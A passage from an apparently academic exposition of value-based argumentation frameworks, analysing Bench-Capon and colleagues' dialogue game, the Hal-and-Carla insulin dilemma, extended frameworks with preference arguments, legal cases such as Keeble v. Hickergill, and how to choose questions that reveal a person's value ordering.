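- W3: add an optional argument that successfully but not definitely attacks y, and declare that its value ranks above y's. The new argument must not conflict with anything in the position.
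- W4: add an optional argument that attacks y but does conflict with the position, and declare whatever preferences make the conflicting attacks fail. If the new argument's attack on y is not already definite, she must also rank its value above y's.

*Dialectical construction of argument positions*, a shorter account of the game, has almost the same four replies, except that its W2 protects all of y's targets at once. Under the 2007 rules, the proponent protects one target at a time, and the opponent can play y again if it still defeats another target.

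The proponent tries the replies in the order W1 to W4 to commit herself to as little as possible. Any argument she adds may have attackers that she must then answer. A preference, once declared, binds her for the rest of the game and covers all arguments with those two values. If she ranks life above property to protect one argument, she can no longer use a property argument to defeat a life argument elsewhere. Bench-Capon and colleagues regard declaring a preference as a greater commitment than adding an argument.

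W1 comes first because it adds only an argument, and W2 comes next because it adds only a preference. W3 and W4 each add both, but W4 needs further preferences to fit the new argument into the position.

This order only suggests where to look first, and following it can lose a game that the proponent could have won. Suppose she desires x, which promotes A. Argument y attacks x, z attacks y, and w attacks z, and all three promote B. She uses W1 to add z, which definitely attacks y. The opponent then plays w, and she has no reply, because w shares z's value and nothing attacks w. If she had instead used W2 to rank A above B, she would have won at once. A rule that forbade W2 whenever W1 was available would make some defensible positions impossible to reach, and the proof that the game can reach every position relies on her being free to choose between the two moves.

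### What winning and losing guarantee

Bench-Capon and colleagues prove that the game is sound. If the proponent wins, the arguments she played form a position, and the preferences she declared describe an audience for which that position is admissible. They also claim that the game is complete, meaning that if some position contains all her desired arguments, she can win at least one game.

Completeness does not guarantee that the proponent will win every game. When she has no legal move, an earlier choice may be the cause, so she has to go back and try the alternatives. Bench-Capon and colleagues say that a proponent with no legal move cannot extend her desired arguments into a position, but that follows only after every alternative has failed. Checking them all may take a very long time. When one argument is desired and all the others are optional, the game is much the same problem as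 deciding whether any value ordering makes a given argument acceptable, which is NP-complete.

If she does run out of alternatives, she has to sort the arguments again. *Dialectical construction of argument positions* recommends removing the source of the conflict if the desired arguments are incompatible. If they are compatible but she cannot defend them, it says only that she must reconsider the sorting. Bench-Capon and colleagues left this for further research in their 2005 technical report, and did so again in 2007. She therefore learns from the game that she wants too much, but not what to give up.

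A win also may not reveal every preference her position depends on, because both results allow audiences that leave values unranked. Suppose she desires x and z, which promote A. Argument y, which promotes B, attacks x, and z attacks y. If she has not ranked A and B, z's attack on y succeeds and the rules do not let the opponent play y, so she wins without declaring any preference. But if she ranks B above A, y defeats x and z can no longer defeat y, so she cannot defend x. Her position depends on ranking A above B, but the game never requires her to declare that. Step 5a of FIND AUDIENCE has the same problem because it also relies on an attack that a later preference could block.

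In a slightly larger framework, the proponent can win with arguments that no complete ordering supports. Suppose x promotes A and is attacked by y, which promotes B, and w, which promotes A. Argument u, which promotes A, attacks y, and t, which promotes B, attacks w. If the proponent leaves A and B unranked, u and t defend x, and the three form a position. If A ranks above B, t cannot defeat w, and w defeats x. If B ranks above A, u cannot defeat y, and y defeats x.

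A proponent who desires x, u and t wins this game immediately. If she desires only x and treats u and t as optional, she always loses, because answering one attacker requires a preference that makes the other unanswerable. This contradicts the completeness claim as stated, since x, u and t form a position that contains x. The loss is still the more useful result, because nobody who has ranked both values can accept x. Earlier in the same paper, Bench-Capon and colleagues use a framework with these attacks to show that an argument can be acceptable in Dung's framework but indefensible once the audience ranks its values.

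Two changes would close the gap. First, a position would have to be admissible under at least one complete ordering. Second, the opponent could play any attacker that the position does not definitely attack, and the proponent could reply by ranking the value of an argument already in her position above the attacker's value. Every complete ordering compatible with her declared preferences would then support her final position.

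### Hal, Carla and the insulin

Bench-Capon and colleagues apply the game to a longer version of the dilemma in which Hal can save his life only by taking Carla's insulin. The arguments come from *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning*, in which Atkinson and Bench-Capon described each person by whether he or she has insulin, has money and is alive, worked out what each action would lead to, and raised objections to every reason for acting. The 2007 version has 12 arguments, and its values are Hal's life (LH), Carla's life (LC), Hal's wealth (WH) and Carla's wealth (WC).

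| Argument | Content | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Hal should take the insulin, or he will die | LH |
| A2 | Hal should not take it, or Carla may die | LC |
| A3 | Hal should compensate Carla, so that she does not die | LC |
| A4 | Carla has money | truth |
| A5 | Carla should buy insulin, so that Hal keeps his money | WH |
| A6 | Carla has no money | truth |
| A7 | Carla should not buy insulin, so that she keeps her money | WC |
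| A8 | Hal has money | truth |
| A9 | Hal has no money | truth |
| A10 | Even if Carla has money, Hal should not take the insulin, because it would cost her money | WC |
| A11 | Even if Hal has money, he should not compensate Carla, because it would cost him money | WH |
| A12 | Carla should buy insulin, so that she does not die | LC |

Every audience ranks truth above the other four values. A4 and A6 attack each other, and so do A8 and A9. Each pair forms a cycle within a single value, which the framework normally excludes, but the parties can settle these cycles by saying which statement is true.

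Suppose Hal and Carla both have money, and the aim is to find an ordering they can agree on. Hal knows that A8 is true and desires A1, because he wants to live. Carla knows that A4 is true and desires A3, because she wants compensation. The desired arguments are therefore A1, A3, A4 and A8. Hal also wants to reject A2 and A10.

None of the desired arguments attacks another, so the first phase ends immediately. The opponent cannot play A2 against A1, because A4 defeats A2, and he cannot play A9 against A3, because A8 defeats A9. He plays A10, which attacks A1 on the ground that taking the insulin would cost Carla money. Nothing in the framework attacks A10, so the proponent cannot use W1 and instead uses W2, ranking LH above WC. The opponent then plays A11, which attacks A3 on the ground that compensation would cost Hal money. Nothing attacks A11 either, so she ranks LC above WH. The opponent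 has no further move.

There are 24 strict orderings of the four values, and each of the two preferences halves the number, so 6 remain:

- LH, LC, WH, WC
- LH, LC, WC, WH
- LC, LH, WH, WC
- LC, LH, WC, WH
- LH, WC, LC, WH
- LC, WH, LH, WC

The position holds under all six orderings. The last two rank somebody's money above that same person's life, but Bench-Capon and colleagues assume that everyone prefers life to wealth. The other four rank both lives above both people's wealth, and differ only in whose life and whose wealth come first. The game does not settle those questions because Hal and Carla can agree without answering them.

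The result excludes what Bench-Capon and colleagues call a selfish Hal and a sacrificial Carla, who both rank Hal's interests above Carla's in every respect. It also excludes a selfish Carla and a sacrificial Hal. It allows a self-interested Hal, who puts his own life first but ranks Carla's life above his money. W2 is the only possible answer to A10 and A11, so anyone with a complete ordering who accepts A1 and A3 must rank LH above WC and LC above WH.

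Now suppose Hal also wants to keep his money. He drops A3 from the desired arguments and adds A5 and A11, so he now desires A1, A4, A5, A8 and A11. The opponent plays A7 against A5, and Hal, as proponent, ranks WH above WC. The opponent then plays A10 against A1, Hal ranks LH above WC, and the game ends.

These two preferences leave 8 of the 24 orderings. Hal's life and wealth must both rank above Carla's wealth but can come in either order, and Carla's life can go in any of the four places around these three. Hal also declared two preferences in the earlier game, but more orderings remain here because both preferences rank Carla's wealth lower and so overlap. Carla cannot belong to this audience, since she desires A3 and rejects A11. Bench-Capon and colleagues conclude that Hal must be either selfish or self-interested.

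A self-interested Hal cannot in fact defend these arguments, because this game contains the gap described earlier. Atkinson and Bench-Capon list an attack by A3 on A5, since Carla need not pay for new insulin if Hal ought to compensate her. The opponent cannot play A3, because A11 is in the position and attacks it, and Hal has not ranked LC against WH. But a self-interested Hal ranks Carla's life above his money, so for him A11's attack fails. A3 then defeats A5, and he has to accept that he should compensate her. Three of the eight orderings rank LC above WH, which leaves five that support Hal's position, including a selfish Hal's.

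### Coleman and Christie

The case comes from a disagreement between two legal theorists, Jules Coleman and George Christie. Coleman thought Hal could save himself with Carla's insulin, provided he compensated her. Christie objected that Hal would be justified even if he had no money, because nobody should die of poverty, and so has no duty to compensate her even when he can. Bench-Capon and colleagues compare the two views in the situation where Hal has no money, so both men accept A9.

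Coleman thinks Hal should not take the insulin if he cannot pay for it. He wants A2 and A9 accepted and A1 rejected. In the published game, the opponent plays A5, and the proponent ranks LC above WH. The opponent then plays A4, which attacks A2 because Carla could replace the insulin if she had money. The proponent replies with A6, that Carla has no money, and wins. Coleman's one preference, LC above WH, is compatible with 12 orderings of the values.

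Christie desires A1 and A9, and rejects A2. The opponent plays A10, and the proponent ranks LH above WC. The opponent then plays A2, and the proponent answers with A12, that Carla should buy insulin to save her life. The opponent objects with A6, that Carla has no money, and the proponent replies with A4, that she does. Christie's preference also leaves 12 orderings, though not the same 12.

Bench-Capon and colleagues conclude that the two men disagree about whose interests people may favour, with Coleman favouring Carla and Christie favouring Hal if it is necessary to choose. The two games do not establish this, because a person can rank both LC above WH and LH above WC, as Hal and Carla do in the first game. The clear contradiction between the two positions is over a fact, since Coleman's includes the claim that Carla has no money and Christie's includes the claim that she has. If she does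 have money, A4 defeats A2 under every ordering, and Coleman cannot defend his desired arguments.

The published game for Coleman also departs from the order of replies. According to Atkinson and Bench-Capon, A6 attacks A5 as well as contradicting A4. So when the opponent played A5, the proponent could have used W1 and answered with A6, which deals with both attacks. Coleman would then have won without declaring any preference, so the one he declared was unnecessary.

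The game also does not ensure that Coleman can reject A1. The rules stop the proponent from playing a rejected argument, but the audience she ends up with may still accept it. An audience that ranks Hal's life first accepts A1, because the attacks on it by A2 and A10 both fail. If Carla has no money, the same audience also accepts A2, so it accepts both that Hal should take the insulin and that he should not. It acts on A1 because A2's attack on A1 fails.

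The disagreement about values becomes visible if both men accept the same facts, for example that neither Hal nor Carla has money. A6 and A9 then defeat every argument that attacks A2, so A2 stands. The attacks by A2 and A10 on A1 both fail only if LH ranks above both LC and WC, which is true of 8 of the 24 orderings. Christie must hold one of these to accept A1, and Coleman must hold one of the other 16 to reject it. If both also agree that a life matters more than Carla's money, their dispute depends only on whether Hal's life ranks above hers. This supports Bench-Capon and colleagues' conclusion, but it requires the proponent to show how she defeats the arguments she rejects, a step the game does not include.

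### An example that needs all four replies

In the games about Hal and Carla, the proponent uses only W1 and W2. Bench-Capon and colleagues also give an abstract example with 16 arguments and five values, v1 to v5, in which she needs all four. She desires arguments c, f, i, l, m, n, o and p. The table shows the opponent's moves in order, the proponent's replies, and how many of the 120 complete orderings remain. These counts are not in the paper but follow from the preferences.

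| Opponent plays | Proponent adds | Proponent declares | Reply | Orderings left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m | nothing | v3 above v1 | first phase | 60 |
| b | a | nothing | W1 | 60 |
| e | nothing | v2 above v1 | W2 | 40 |
| h | g | v4 above v2 | W3 | 15 |
| j | nothing | v4 above v3 | W2 | 10 |
| k | j | v3 above v2, v3 above v5 | W4 | 3 |

The first row belongs to the first phase because m is a desired argument and attacks another. In the second row, a and b share the value v1, so a's attack on b is definite and needs no preference. The proponent's final position consists of the eight desired arguments and a, g and j.

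Her declared preferences rank v4 first, then v3, v2 and v1, with v5 somewhere below v3. Three orderings remain, because v5 could come just after v3, between v2 and v1, or last. Six exchanges have taken her from no ranking to an almost complete one. After the first phase, v2, v4 and v5 were still unranked, and she declared most of her preferences about them in replies where she could have chosen differently.

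Both players use the argument j. The opponent plays it against g, which the proponent has just added, and she makes that attack fail by ranking v4 above v3. When he then plays k, she uses j to defeat it. But o, one of her desired arguments, attacks j. Her reply is a W4 because she must rank j's value, v3, above o's value, v5, as well as above k's value, v2.

The opponent's use of j breaks the printed rules. The opponent may not play an argument that something in the position successfully attacks, and o successfully attacks j because the proponent has not yet ranked v3 against v5. If he went straight to k, the proponent would still add j and would have to declare in the same reply that v4 ranks above v3, so she would finish with the same preferences. The slip does no harm in this example, but it suggests that Bench-Capon and colleagues were thinking of a game in which the opponent can make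 any attack that the position does not definitely defeat, as in the repair above. They also mention a reply that W1 to W4 do not cover, in which the proponent chooses preferences that let an argument already in her position, such as o, defeat j.

If she had instead ranked v5 above v3, o would have defeated j, j would not have been available to defeat k, and she would have had to go back and change her reply. Bench-Capon and colleagues conclude that, in general, when the proponent has to declare a preference, she should choose one that keeps optional arguments available rather than one that defeats them, because she may need them later.

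Their other suggestion is to answer an unwanted argument, where possible, with one that promotes the same value, because that attack succeeds however the values are ranked. In the example, both q and a could defeat b, but q promotes v2, so its attack succeeds only if v1 does not rank above v2. The proponent chooses a. Choosing q would not have committed her to an extra preference, since she ranks v2 above v1 in her next reply anyway, but she could not have known this when she answered b.

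Neither rule removes the need to backtrack. In the earlier example, the proponent followed the advice to use an argument of the same value when she added z, and she lost because she could not answer an argument that attacked z. It would help to check what attacks an optional argument before playing it. Bench-Capon and colleagues offer the two rules as possibilities and did not test how much backtracking either would save.

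## Withdrawing a commitment and arguing about the ordering itself

In the 2007 game, the proponent sometimes has to declare a value preference that her argument does not depend on. Modgil and Bench-Capon showed this fault with a cycle of three arguments, A5 (life), A6 and A7 (both property), in which an audience accepts A5 whichever value it ranks higher.

Suppose the proponent desires only A5 and has not ranked the two values. The opponent attacks A5 with A6. The proponent cannot answer with A7 alone, because although A7 attacks A6, A5 attacks A7. She can use W2 to rank life above property, or use W4 to add A7 and rank property above life, so that A5 does not defeat A7. Either reply wins the game. In Bench-Capon's earlier game in *Agreeing to Differ*, she can only rank life above property, because playing A5 makes A7 unavailable.

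She could have accepted A5 with either ranking of life and property, and the one in the record depends on which reply she happened to pick. An examiner can make good use of this to extract a commitment, as in *Asking the Right Question*. But the record doesn't show how she ranks her values, and anyone who reads it afterwards may wrongly assume that it does.

### Preferences as arguments

Modgil and Bench-Capon's remedy treats a value preference as an argument, which other arguments can attack and a player can withdraw. It uses extended argumentation frameworks, which Modgil had introduced so that people could argue about preferences. Arguments in an ordinary framework can attack only other arguments, but in an extended framework they can also attack attacks.

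Their example is a dispute about the weather. One person says that London will be dry today because the BBC forecast sunshine, and another says that it will be wet because CNN forecast rain. These two arguments attack each other. The first person adds that the BBC is more trustworthy, which attacks the CNN argument's attack on the BBC argument. The second replies that statistics show CNN to be more accurate, which attacks the BBC argument's attack on the CNN argument. These two preferences contradict each other, so they also attack each other. The second person then says that statistics are a better basis for comparison than instinct. This cancels the trustworthiness argument's attack on the accuracy argument, so the argument for rain prevails.

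An extended framework consists of a set of arguments, a set R of attacks between them, and a set D of pairs (z, (x, y)), each meaning that z attacks the attack of x on y. Relative to a set of arguments S, x defeats y if x attacks y and no member of S attacks that attack. To defend one of its members, S must defeat every argument that defeats that member. S must also defeat any argument that attacks one of the attacks used in this defence.

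For values, the framework has up to three layers. The bottom layer contains the original arguments. The middle layer contains value preferences. The preference "v above w" attacks every attack from an argument promoting w on an argument promoting v. The top layer contains audiences, each a complete ordering of the values. An audience settles conflicts between opposite preferences by cancelling the attacks of the preferences it disagrees with.

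Modgil and Bench-Capon then rewrite the extended framework as an ordinary one. They replace each attack of x on y with a chain of three attacks. Argument x attacks a new argument, "x is rejected", which attacks a second new argument, "x defeats y", which attacks y. A preference that attacked the original attack now attacks "x defeats y". The arguments no longer need values, and every attack succeeds, so any method designed for Dung's frameworks will work.

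They prove that the rewriting preserves the results. When every audience is represented, an argument is objectively acceptable if it belongs to every preferred extension of the rewritten framework, and acceptable under at least one ordering if it belongs to at least one preferred extension. The proof requires attacks on attacks to come only from the layer above. Bench-Capon and Modgil, in *Case Law in Extended Argumentation Frameworks*, mention that the rewriting fails for a framework in which x attacks y and y attacks that attack. This cannot happen with values, since only preferences and audiences attack attacks.

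The three-argument cycle becomes a framework of 11 arguments: the original three, a "rejected" argument for each, a "defeats" argument for each attack, and the two preferences. Playing A5 now excludes only "A5 is rejected". A7 stays available to the proponent without her having to declare anything.

### The game for A5

The players use a game for ordinary frameworks from Dunne and Bench-Capon's *Two Party Immediate Response Disputes*. Each player answers the other's latest argument. A player who cannot answer may withdraw an earlier argument and try another line, if there is one.

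| Round | Proponent plays | Opponent plays | Preferences held afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A5 | A6 defeats A5 | none |
| 2 | life above property | property above life | proponent: life above property; opponent: property above life |
| 3 | withdraws life above property; A6 is rejected | A6 | opponent: property above life |
| 4 | A7 defeats A6 | A7 is rejected | opponent: property above life |
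| 5 | A7 | no move | opponent: property above life |

In round 2, the proponent claims that A6 does not defeat A5 because life ranks higher. The opponent can answer only with the opposite preference. The proponent cannot defend her preference against his, so in round 3 she withdraws it and turns to her other defence, that A6 is itself rejected. The opponent defends A6, and she replies that A7 defeats it. He says that A7 is rejected, and she plays A7.

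To continue, the opponent would have to say that A5 defeats A7, but he cannot, because his declared preference for property over life attacks that claim. He cannot withdraw the preference either, because he would then have no answer to the proponent's move in round 2. The proponent ends committed to A5, "A6 is rejected", "A7 defeats A6" and A7, with no value preference. The opponent ends committed to "A6 defeats A5", property above life, A6 and "A7 is rejected".

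The game works as a proof by cases, with one case for each ranking of life and property. The proponent does not have to say which ranking she holds, because the opponent must choose one to block her first defence, and that ranking allows her second.

The opponent therefore makes the forced commitment instead of the proponent. An observer who took his declaration as evidence of his values would repeat the earlier mistake, this time about the opponent. No value ordering supports all of his final commitments, since an audience that ranks property above life rejects A6.

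When the proponent defends A6, she does need a preference. The opponent says that A7 defeats A6, and she eventually replies that A5 defeats A7. He answers that property ranks above life, and she answers that life ranks above property. He then withdraws his preference and says instead that A6 defeats A5, and she wins by using her preference again. She has no other defence, so she cannot withdraw it. Modgil and Bench-Capon point out that the opponent need not agree with her preference. He has lost a game about whether some audience can accept A6, and he may belong to a different audience.

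### When the old fault returns

The two games use different rules for the opponent. In the game for A5, he replies with property above life even though the proponent's preference already attacks it, but in the game for A6 he may not make such a reply. *Metalevel Argumentation*, a later and longer paper by Modgil and Bench-Capon, explains the difference. To show that at least one audience accepts an argument, the proponent may hold on to a preference, and the opponent may not use anything she has attacked. To show that every audience accepts it, she must deal with whatever preference he chooses.

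If the players defended A5 under the rule for A6, the proponent would declare life above property in round 2, the opponent would have no reply, and the record would again include a preference she did not need. The remedy therefore works only if the system first tests whether the argument is acceptable under every ordering.

The order of her replies matters too. Suppose that in round 2 she says that A6 is rejected and leaves the preference for later. Eventually the opponent says that A5 defeats A7. She responds by ranking property above life, and he responds by ranking life above property. She withdraws, returns to the beginning and defends A5 by ranking life above property, which he can no longer contradict. She still wins, but the record now shows her declaring one ranking, withdrawing it and finishing with the opposite one.

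Modgil and Bench-Capon question the 2007 advice to try arguments before preferences, since a proponent who starts with a preference may be able to drop it. In the later paper they say that the proponent avoids committing to any audience, whichever she tries first. She never ends up asserting a complete ordering, but in their version of the game her final defence includes a statement ranking life against property in both cases.

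### What the extra arguments cost

A framework with n values needs n(n − 1) preference arguments, one for each ordered pair, so 2 for two values, 20 for five and 90 for ten. Representing whole audiences takes n! arguments, one for each complete ordering. Modgil and Bench-Capon accept the first number of arguments but consider the second impractical for even a moderate number of values.

The version without audience arguments has a weakness that Modgil and Bench-Capon do not discuss. "A above B" and "B above A" attack each other, but "A above B", "B above C" and "C above A" do not attack one another. If a defence needs all three, the proponent can declare them and win, although no ordering can contain them all. Modgil and Bench-Capon count it as an advantage that players no longer need separate checks to keep their preferences consistent. With three or more values, however, preference arguments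 alone prevent only direct contradictions. This version still needs the rule from the 2007 game, which forbids any preference that contradicts what follows from earlier ones.

### Giving reasons for a preference

Once preferences are arguments, a player can support them with reasons. Bench-Capon and Modgil stress that a preference argument is meant to persuade someone to adopt the preference, not just to state that somebody holds it. It might cite a precedent, or it might appeal to feeling, as Christie did in putting Hal's life above Carla's property on the grounds that nobody should have to die because they are poor.

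In a persuasion dialogue, according to Atkinson and Bench-Capon, the listener's value ordering determines which arguments succeed, so a speaker who can find no argument that suits it must first try to change the ordering. In deliberation, no party can impose an ordering, and the group looks for one that everyone can accept.

Bench-Capon and Modgil work through an example from the law on wild animals, which includes *Pierson v. Post*. Their framework has 24 arguments and five values: clear law, useful activity, economic activity, property rights, and the principle that courts should not make law. Instead of representing all 120 orderings separately, they give reasons that each rule out a group of them:

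- M1: economic benefit is tangible and measurable, and mere usefulness is not, so economic activity ranks above useful activity. This rules out 60 orderings.
- M2: where no specific law protects a right, clarity is essential to prevent endless litigation, so clear law ranks above economic activity. This also rules out 60.
- M3: where there is specific legislation, courts must apply it, so property rights rank above clear law. This rules out another 60, many of them the same.
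- M4: judges must respect the constitutional limits on their powers, so the principle that courts should not make law comes first. This rules out 96.

One ordering survives all four: courts should not make law, property rights, clear law, economic activity, useful activity.

An opponent can attack the reasons for an ordering. Bench-Capon and Modgil add M5, the argument that economic activity ranks above clear law because people should have the same right to the fruits of their labour as to the fruits of their property. They say that because M5 attacks M2, a different ordering becomes acceptable, and they name one with clear law last. But M1, M3, M4 and M5 together leave five possible orderings, because they do not rank property rights against economic activity, or clear law against useful activity. Defeating a reason can therefore leave the ordering more open than before instead of replacing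 it with another.

M4 then defeats M5, on the ground that judges who extended the protection of property to labour would be making law. This restores M2 and the original ordering. But M4 relies on the value it puts first, so someone who thinks judges may develop the law has no reason to accept it. Bench-Capon and Modgil find this view in Livingston's dissent in *Pierson*, where he claimed a right "to establish a rule for ourselves". The reasons have no values attached in this framework, so all their attacks succeed. Modgil and Bench-Capon allow for a further layer in which people argue about preferences between audiences, but the same question could arise there. Giving reasons for an ordering makes it easier to see what it rests on, but does not guarantee that everyone will accept it.

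### Conceding an argument without conceding a preference

Bench-Capon and Modgil also replay *Keeble v. Hickergill*, a 1707 English case, as a 15-move game. Keeble lured ducks to his pond and shot them for sale. Hickergill maliciously scared them away with gunfire, and the court found for Keeble.

The proponent claims that Keeble had a right to the ducks. The opponent objects that Keeble never possessed them, an argument that promotes clear law. The proponent first replies that a reasonable prospect of capture is enough, which promotes useful activity. When the opponent ranks clear law above useful activity, she withdraws the argument without disputing the ranking and argues instead that Keeble was earning his livelihood. The opponent ranks clear law above economic activity, and she withdraws that argument too. She then argues that Keeble owned the land. When the opponent ranks clear law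 above property rights, she contests the preference, puts forward the complete ordering that survived M1 to M4, and defends it with M3. The opponent finally objects that Keeble had not confined the ducks. The proponent answers that unbranded animals living on land belong to its owner, and wins.

Her silence about the first two preferences does not show that she agrees with them, because she had another defence and used it. When she did contest a preference, she put forward a complete ordering of five values, which committed her on ten pairs, although her argument needed only the preference for property rights over clear law. Bench-Capon and Modgil note that audiences could also be partial orderings, which would let her declare less.

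Her claim does not depend even on that one preference. On the arguments available in Keeble's case, ranking any one of useful activity, economic activity or property rights above clear law would be enough, and 90 of the 120 orderings do this. An observer who knows only that someone sides with Keeble can rule out the 30 that rank clear law above all three.

Bench-Capon and Modgil think a lawyer's stronger lines of argument usually avoid arguments about audiences. An observer also learns the least from these lines about how the lawyer ranks values.

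### Disagreeing about what a value means

Two people may state the same preference but mean different things by it. In *Arguing About Preferences And Decisions*, van der Weide, Dignum and colleagues study how people can argue about what a value consists of. They represent a value as a "perspective", which orders the possible outcomes from worse to better, and break it down into more specific perspectives until each depends on something observable, such as price or neighbourhood.

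In their example, two agents are choosing houses and both value fun. For one, fun means living centrally, near friends and restaurants, and for the other it means living close to nature. If both said they ranked fun above comfort, a dialogue system would record the same preference for each, yet the same house could count as more fun for one and less for the other. Breaking the value down also gives the other party something to attack. They could object that a city centre is too noisy to be fun, or that the cost of a house includes taxes and heating as well as its price.

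The first agent lives in a suburb and considers buying a house downtown for $220,000. It ranks cost above fun and fun above comfort. The house downtown would be more fun, but staying put costs nothing and is quieter, so the agent stays. With this ranking it would reject every house, however cheap, because any price is higher than zero. Van der Weide and colleagues recognise that a saving of one dollar can outweigh any gain in a lower-ranked value, and suggest that measuring the distance between outcomes might solve this problem.

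They take each agent's ranking of perspectives as given, so their agents can argue about what fun is but not about whether it should rank above comfort. A system that lets people argue about values needs to handle both questions. Otherwise, it may mistake a disagreement about what a value means for one about its rank.

### Questioning a preference

Modgil's *Towards a General Framework for Dialogues that Accommodate Reasoning About Preferences* sets out rules for a dialogue in which players can ask each other to justify their preferences. A player can make an argument, ask why a premise holds, concede a statement, or make a "prefer" move, which argues for ranking one argument above another. The other player can then ask for a justification of that preference, attack the reason given for it, or argue for the opposite preference.

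The system keeps a store of each player's commitments. If the opponent asks why a premise holds, the system removes the premise from the proponent's store unless she simply asserts it again. If she gives a reason, the system replaces the premise with that reason and the rule leading from it to the premise. If she offers nothing, a preference that rests on the premise loses its support without anyone withdrawing it. The system builds its arguments from the two stores combined, so a player can also use a premise the other has supplied.

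A player may use a "prefer" move only against an attack in its finished form. If the opponent makes a bare assertion and then backs it up with reasons when asked, the proponent must compare her argument with the version that includes the reasons, because they may change the attack's strength. The same caution applies to value preferences, since someone may dismiss an objection at first and take it more seriously once they know the reasons for it.

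Modgil's framework handles reasons for preferences in detail, but its preferences hold between arguments, so a system for values would need a rule that translates one into the other. It also lacks moves for retracting arguments, which Modgil and Bench-Capon needed for A5 and which he leaves to future work. He only conjectures that the winner of a perfectly played dialogue is the player whose claim the underlying framework accepts.

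### What a dialogue system should record

The system should record every preference a player declares, not only those she still holds at the end, along with the attack that prompted it and any reasons she gave. If she withdraws a preference, the system should record that and why, because dropping a preference she no longer needs differs from saying that she does not hold it. It should list opponents' preferences separately, since an opponent may declare them only to test a defence.

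Finally, the system should work out which preferences the player's arguments still require. A preference is required if every complete ordering that supports those arguments includes it. The system can test a preference by assuming its reverse, as in the top-down procedure for a full list of accepted arguments. Atkinson and Bench-Capon call such preferences "critical" and describe earlier work on them for a single argument. The test is hard in general, but with five values a program can try all 120 orderings.

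The games above show how far these records can differ:

| Claim defended | Preferences the proponent withdrew | Preferences she held at the end | What the claim requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| A5, trying a preference first | life above property | none | nothing |
| A5, trying the rejection of A6 first | property above life | life above property | nothing |
| A6 | none | life above property | life above property |
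| Keeble's right to the ducks | none | a complete ordering of five values | clear law not above all of useful activity, economic activity and property rights |

When she defends A5 by trying a preference first, and when she defends A6, the preferences she holds at the end match those her claim requires. In the other two games, an observer should infer her ordering from the last column and treat anything else she declares as a possible preference that needs separate evidence.

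## Choosing which argument to put next

In the games so far, an observer learns about an ordering only from moves that the players need for their own purposes. The observer may learn very little, since a proponent can defend A5 without showing how she ranks life and property. Someone who wants to know the ordering can instead choose arguments that test it. The most useful argument is one the person would accept under about half of the orderings still possible and reject under the rest, because either reply then rules out about half of them.

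### Splitting the remaining orderings

A questioner who has a VAF and a computer can choose each argument as follows:

1. List the complete orderings that fit the replies so far.
2. Work out the accepted set under each of them.
3. For each argument, count the orderings under which the person would accept it.
4. Ask about the argument whose count is closest to half.
5. Remove the orderings that the reply contradicts, and repeat until no argument divides those that remain.

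If some orderings are more likely than others, the questioner can add up their probabilities in step 3 instead of counting them. Active learning of reward functions, which teaches AI systems what people want, selects questions in much the same way.

In the city development project from Kim and colleagues, a and b concern sustainability, c and d economics, and e and f traffic. If all six orderings of the three values are equally likely, the possible first questions compare like this:

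| Argument | Orderings left if the person accepts it | Orderings left if the person rejects it | Average number left |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 5 | 4.33 |
| b | 5 | 1 | 4.33 |
| c | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| d | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| e or f | 6 | none | 6 |

The questioner should start with c or d rather than a. If the person accepts a, the questioner learns the whole ordering, but five times out of six the person will reject it, which rules out only that one ordering.

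Suppose the questioner starts with c. If the person rejects it, they rank traffic above economics, and the best next question is a, since accepting it leaves one possible ordering and rejecting it leaves two. If the person accepts c, they rank economics above traffic. Three orderings then remain, which differ only in where sustainability comes, and the questioner can't use any of the six arguments to tell them apart.

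To go further, the questioner must introduce new arguments. One might be g, that the project should replace a car park with a rain garden, which promotes sustainability. Its only attacker could be h, that drivers would then circle the streets looking for a space, which concerns traffic. If nothing attacks h, a person who has ranked all the values accepts g only if they rank sustainability above traffic.

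Always choosing the argument that splits the remaining value orderings most evenly can take more questions than necessary, because it ignores how well later arguments will divide the orderings that are left. Planning the whole sequence in advance avoids this but takes far more computation.

### Critical pairs

A questioner who cares most about one preference needs an argument that reveals it. Dunne and Bench-Capon call an ordered pair of values (v, w) critical for an argument x if at least one complete ordering makes x acceptable and every ordering that does so ranks v above w.

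In the city project, (economics, traffic) is critical for c, and (traffic, economics) is critical for d. Three pairs are critical for a: traffic over economics, economics over sustainability, and traffic over sustainability.

No pair is critical for b, because people with either view of any given pair can accept b. But only one of the six orderings leads a person to reject b, so a rejection identifies their whole ordering. The definition of a critical pair covers only what follows from acceptance, so a questioner who chooses arguments by critical pairs alone would miss this. The procedure above takes both replies into account.

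Testing whether a pair is critical is hard in general, because it requires showing both that some ordering with v above w makes x acceptable and that no ordering with w above v does. Each of these problems is hard on its own. Dunne and Bench-Capon report that the combined problem is complete for D^p, the class of problems that combine an NP question with a co-NP one.

With few values, a program can try every ordering. For a framework with 1,000 arguments, 5,000 attacks and five values, this takes about 720,000 steps, counting one step per argument and one per attack for each ordering. With ten values, it takes more than 20 billion. At that size, a program could use a random sample of the orderings still possible to estimate how each argument would split them.

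### How many questions an ordering takes

Questions like the one about g compare two values directly. If every reply is correct, three such questions are always enough to order three values.

The first question leaves three possible orderings. For example, if the person accepts c, they rank economics above traffic, and sustainability may come first, second or last. The questioner then asks about g. If the person rejects g, they rank sustainability last, and the ordering is complete after two questions. If they accept it, they rank sustainability above traffic, and the questioner needs a third question to find out whether they also rank it above economics.

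The other branch works the same way, so two of the six orderings take two questions and four take three. If all six are equally likely, the average is

(2 × 2 + 4 × 3) / 6 = 8/3, or about 2.67.

No set of yes-or-no questions can always identify a person's ordering of three values in two replies, because two replies can form only four patterns and there are six possible orderings. To be sure of identifying the ordering, the questioner needs at least 7 replies for five values, which have 120 orderings, and at least 22 for ten values. Asking about every pair would take 10 and 45 questions, but the questioner can skip some pairs and infer the rest by transitivity.

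### When some replies are wrong

People misread arguments, press the wrong button or answer without thinking. Suppose that 10% of replies to questions about pairs are wrong, and that the questioner begins with no idea whether a person ranks v above w. After one reply in favour of v, the probability that the person really ranks v higher is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

Starting from even odds, each independent reply multiplies the odds of the ordering it supports by nine. Two replies that agree therefore give odds of 81 to 1, or a probability of about 98.8%, while two that disagree leave the odds even.

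The questioner's prior belief also matters. Someone who is 95% sure that a person ranks life above money, and then gets a single reply suggesting the opposite, should still think it about 68% likely that the person ranks life higher.

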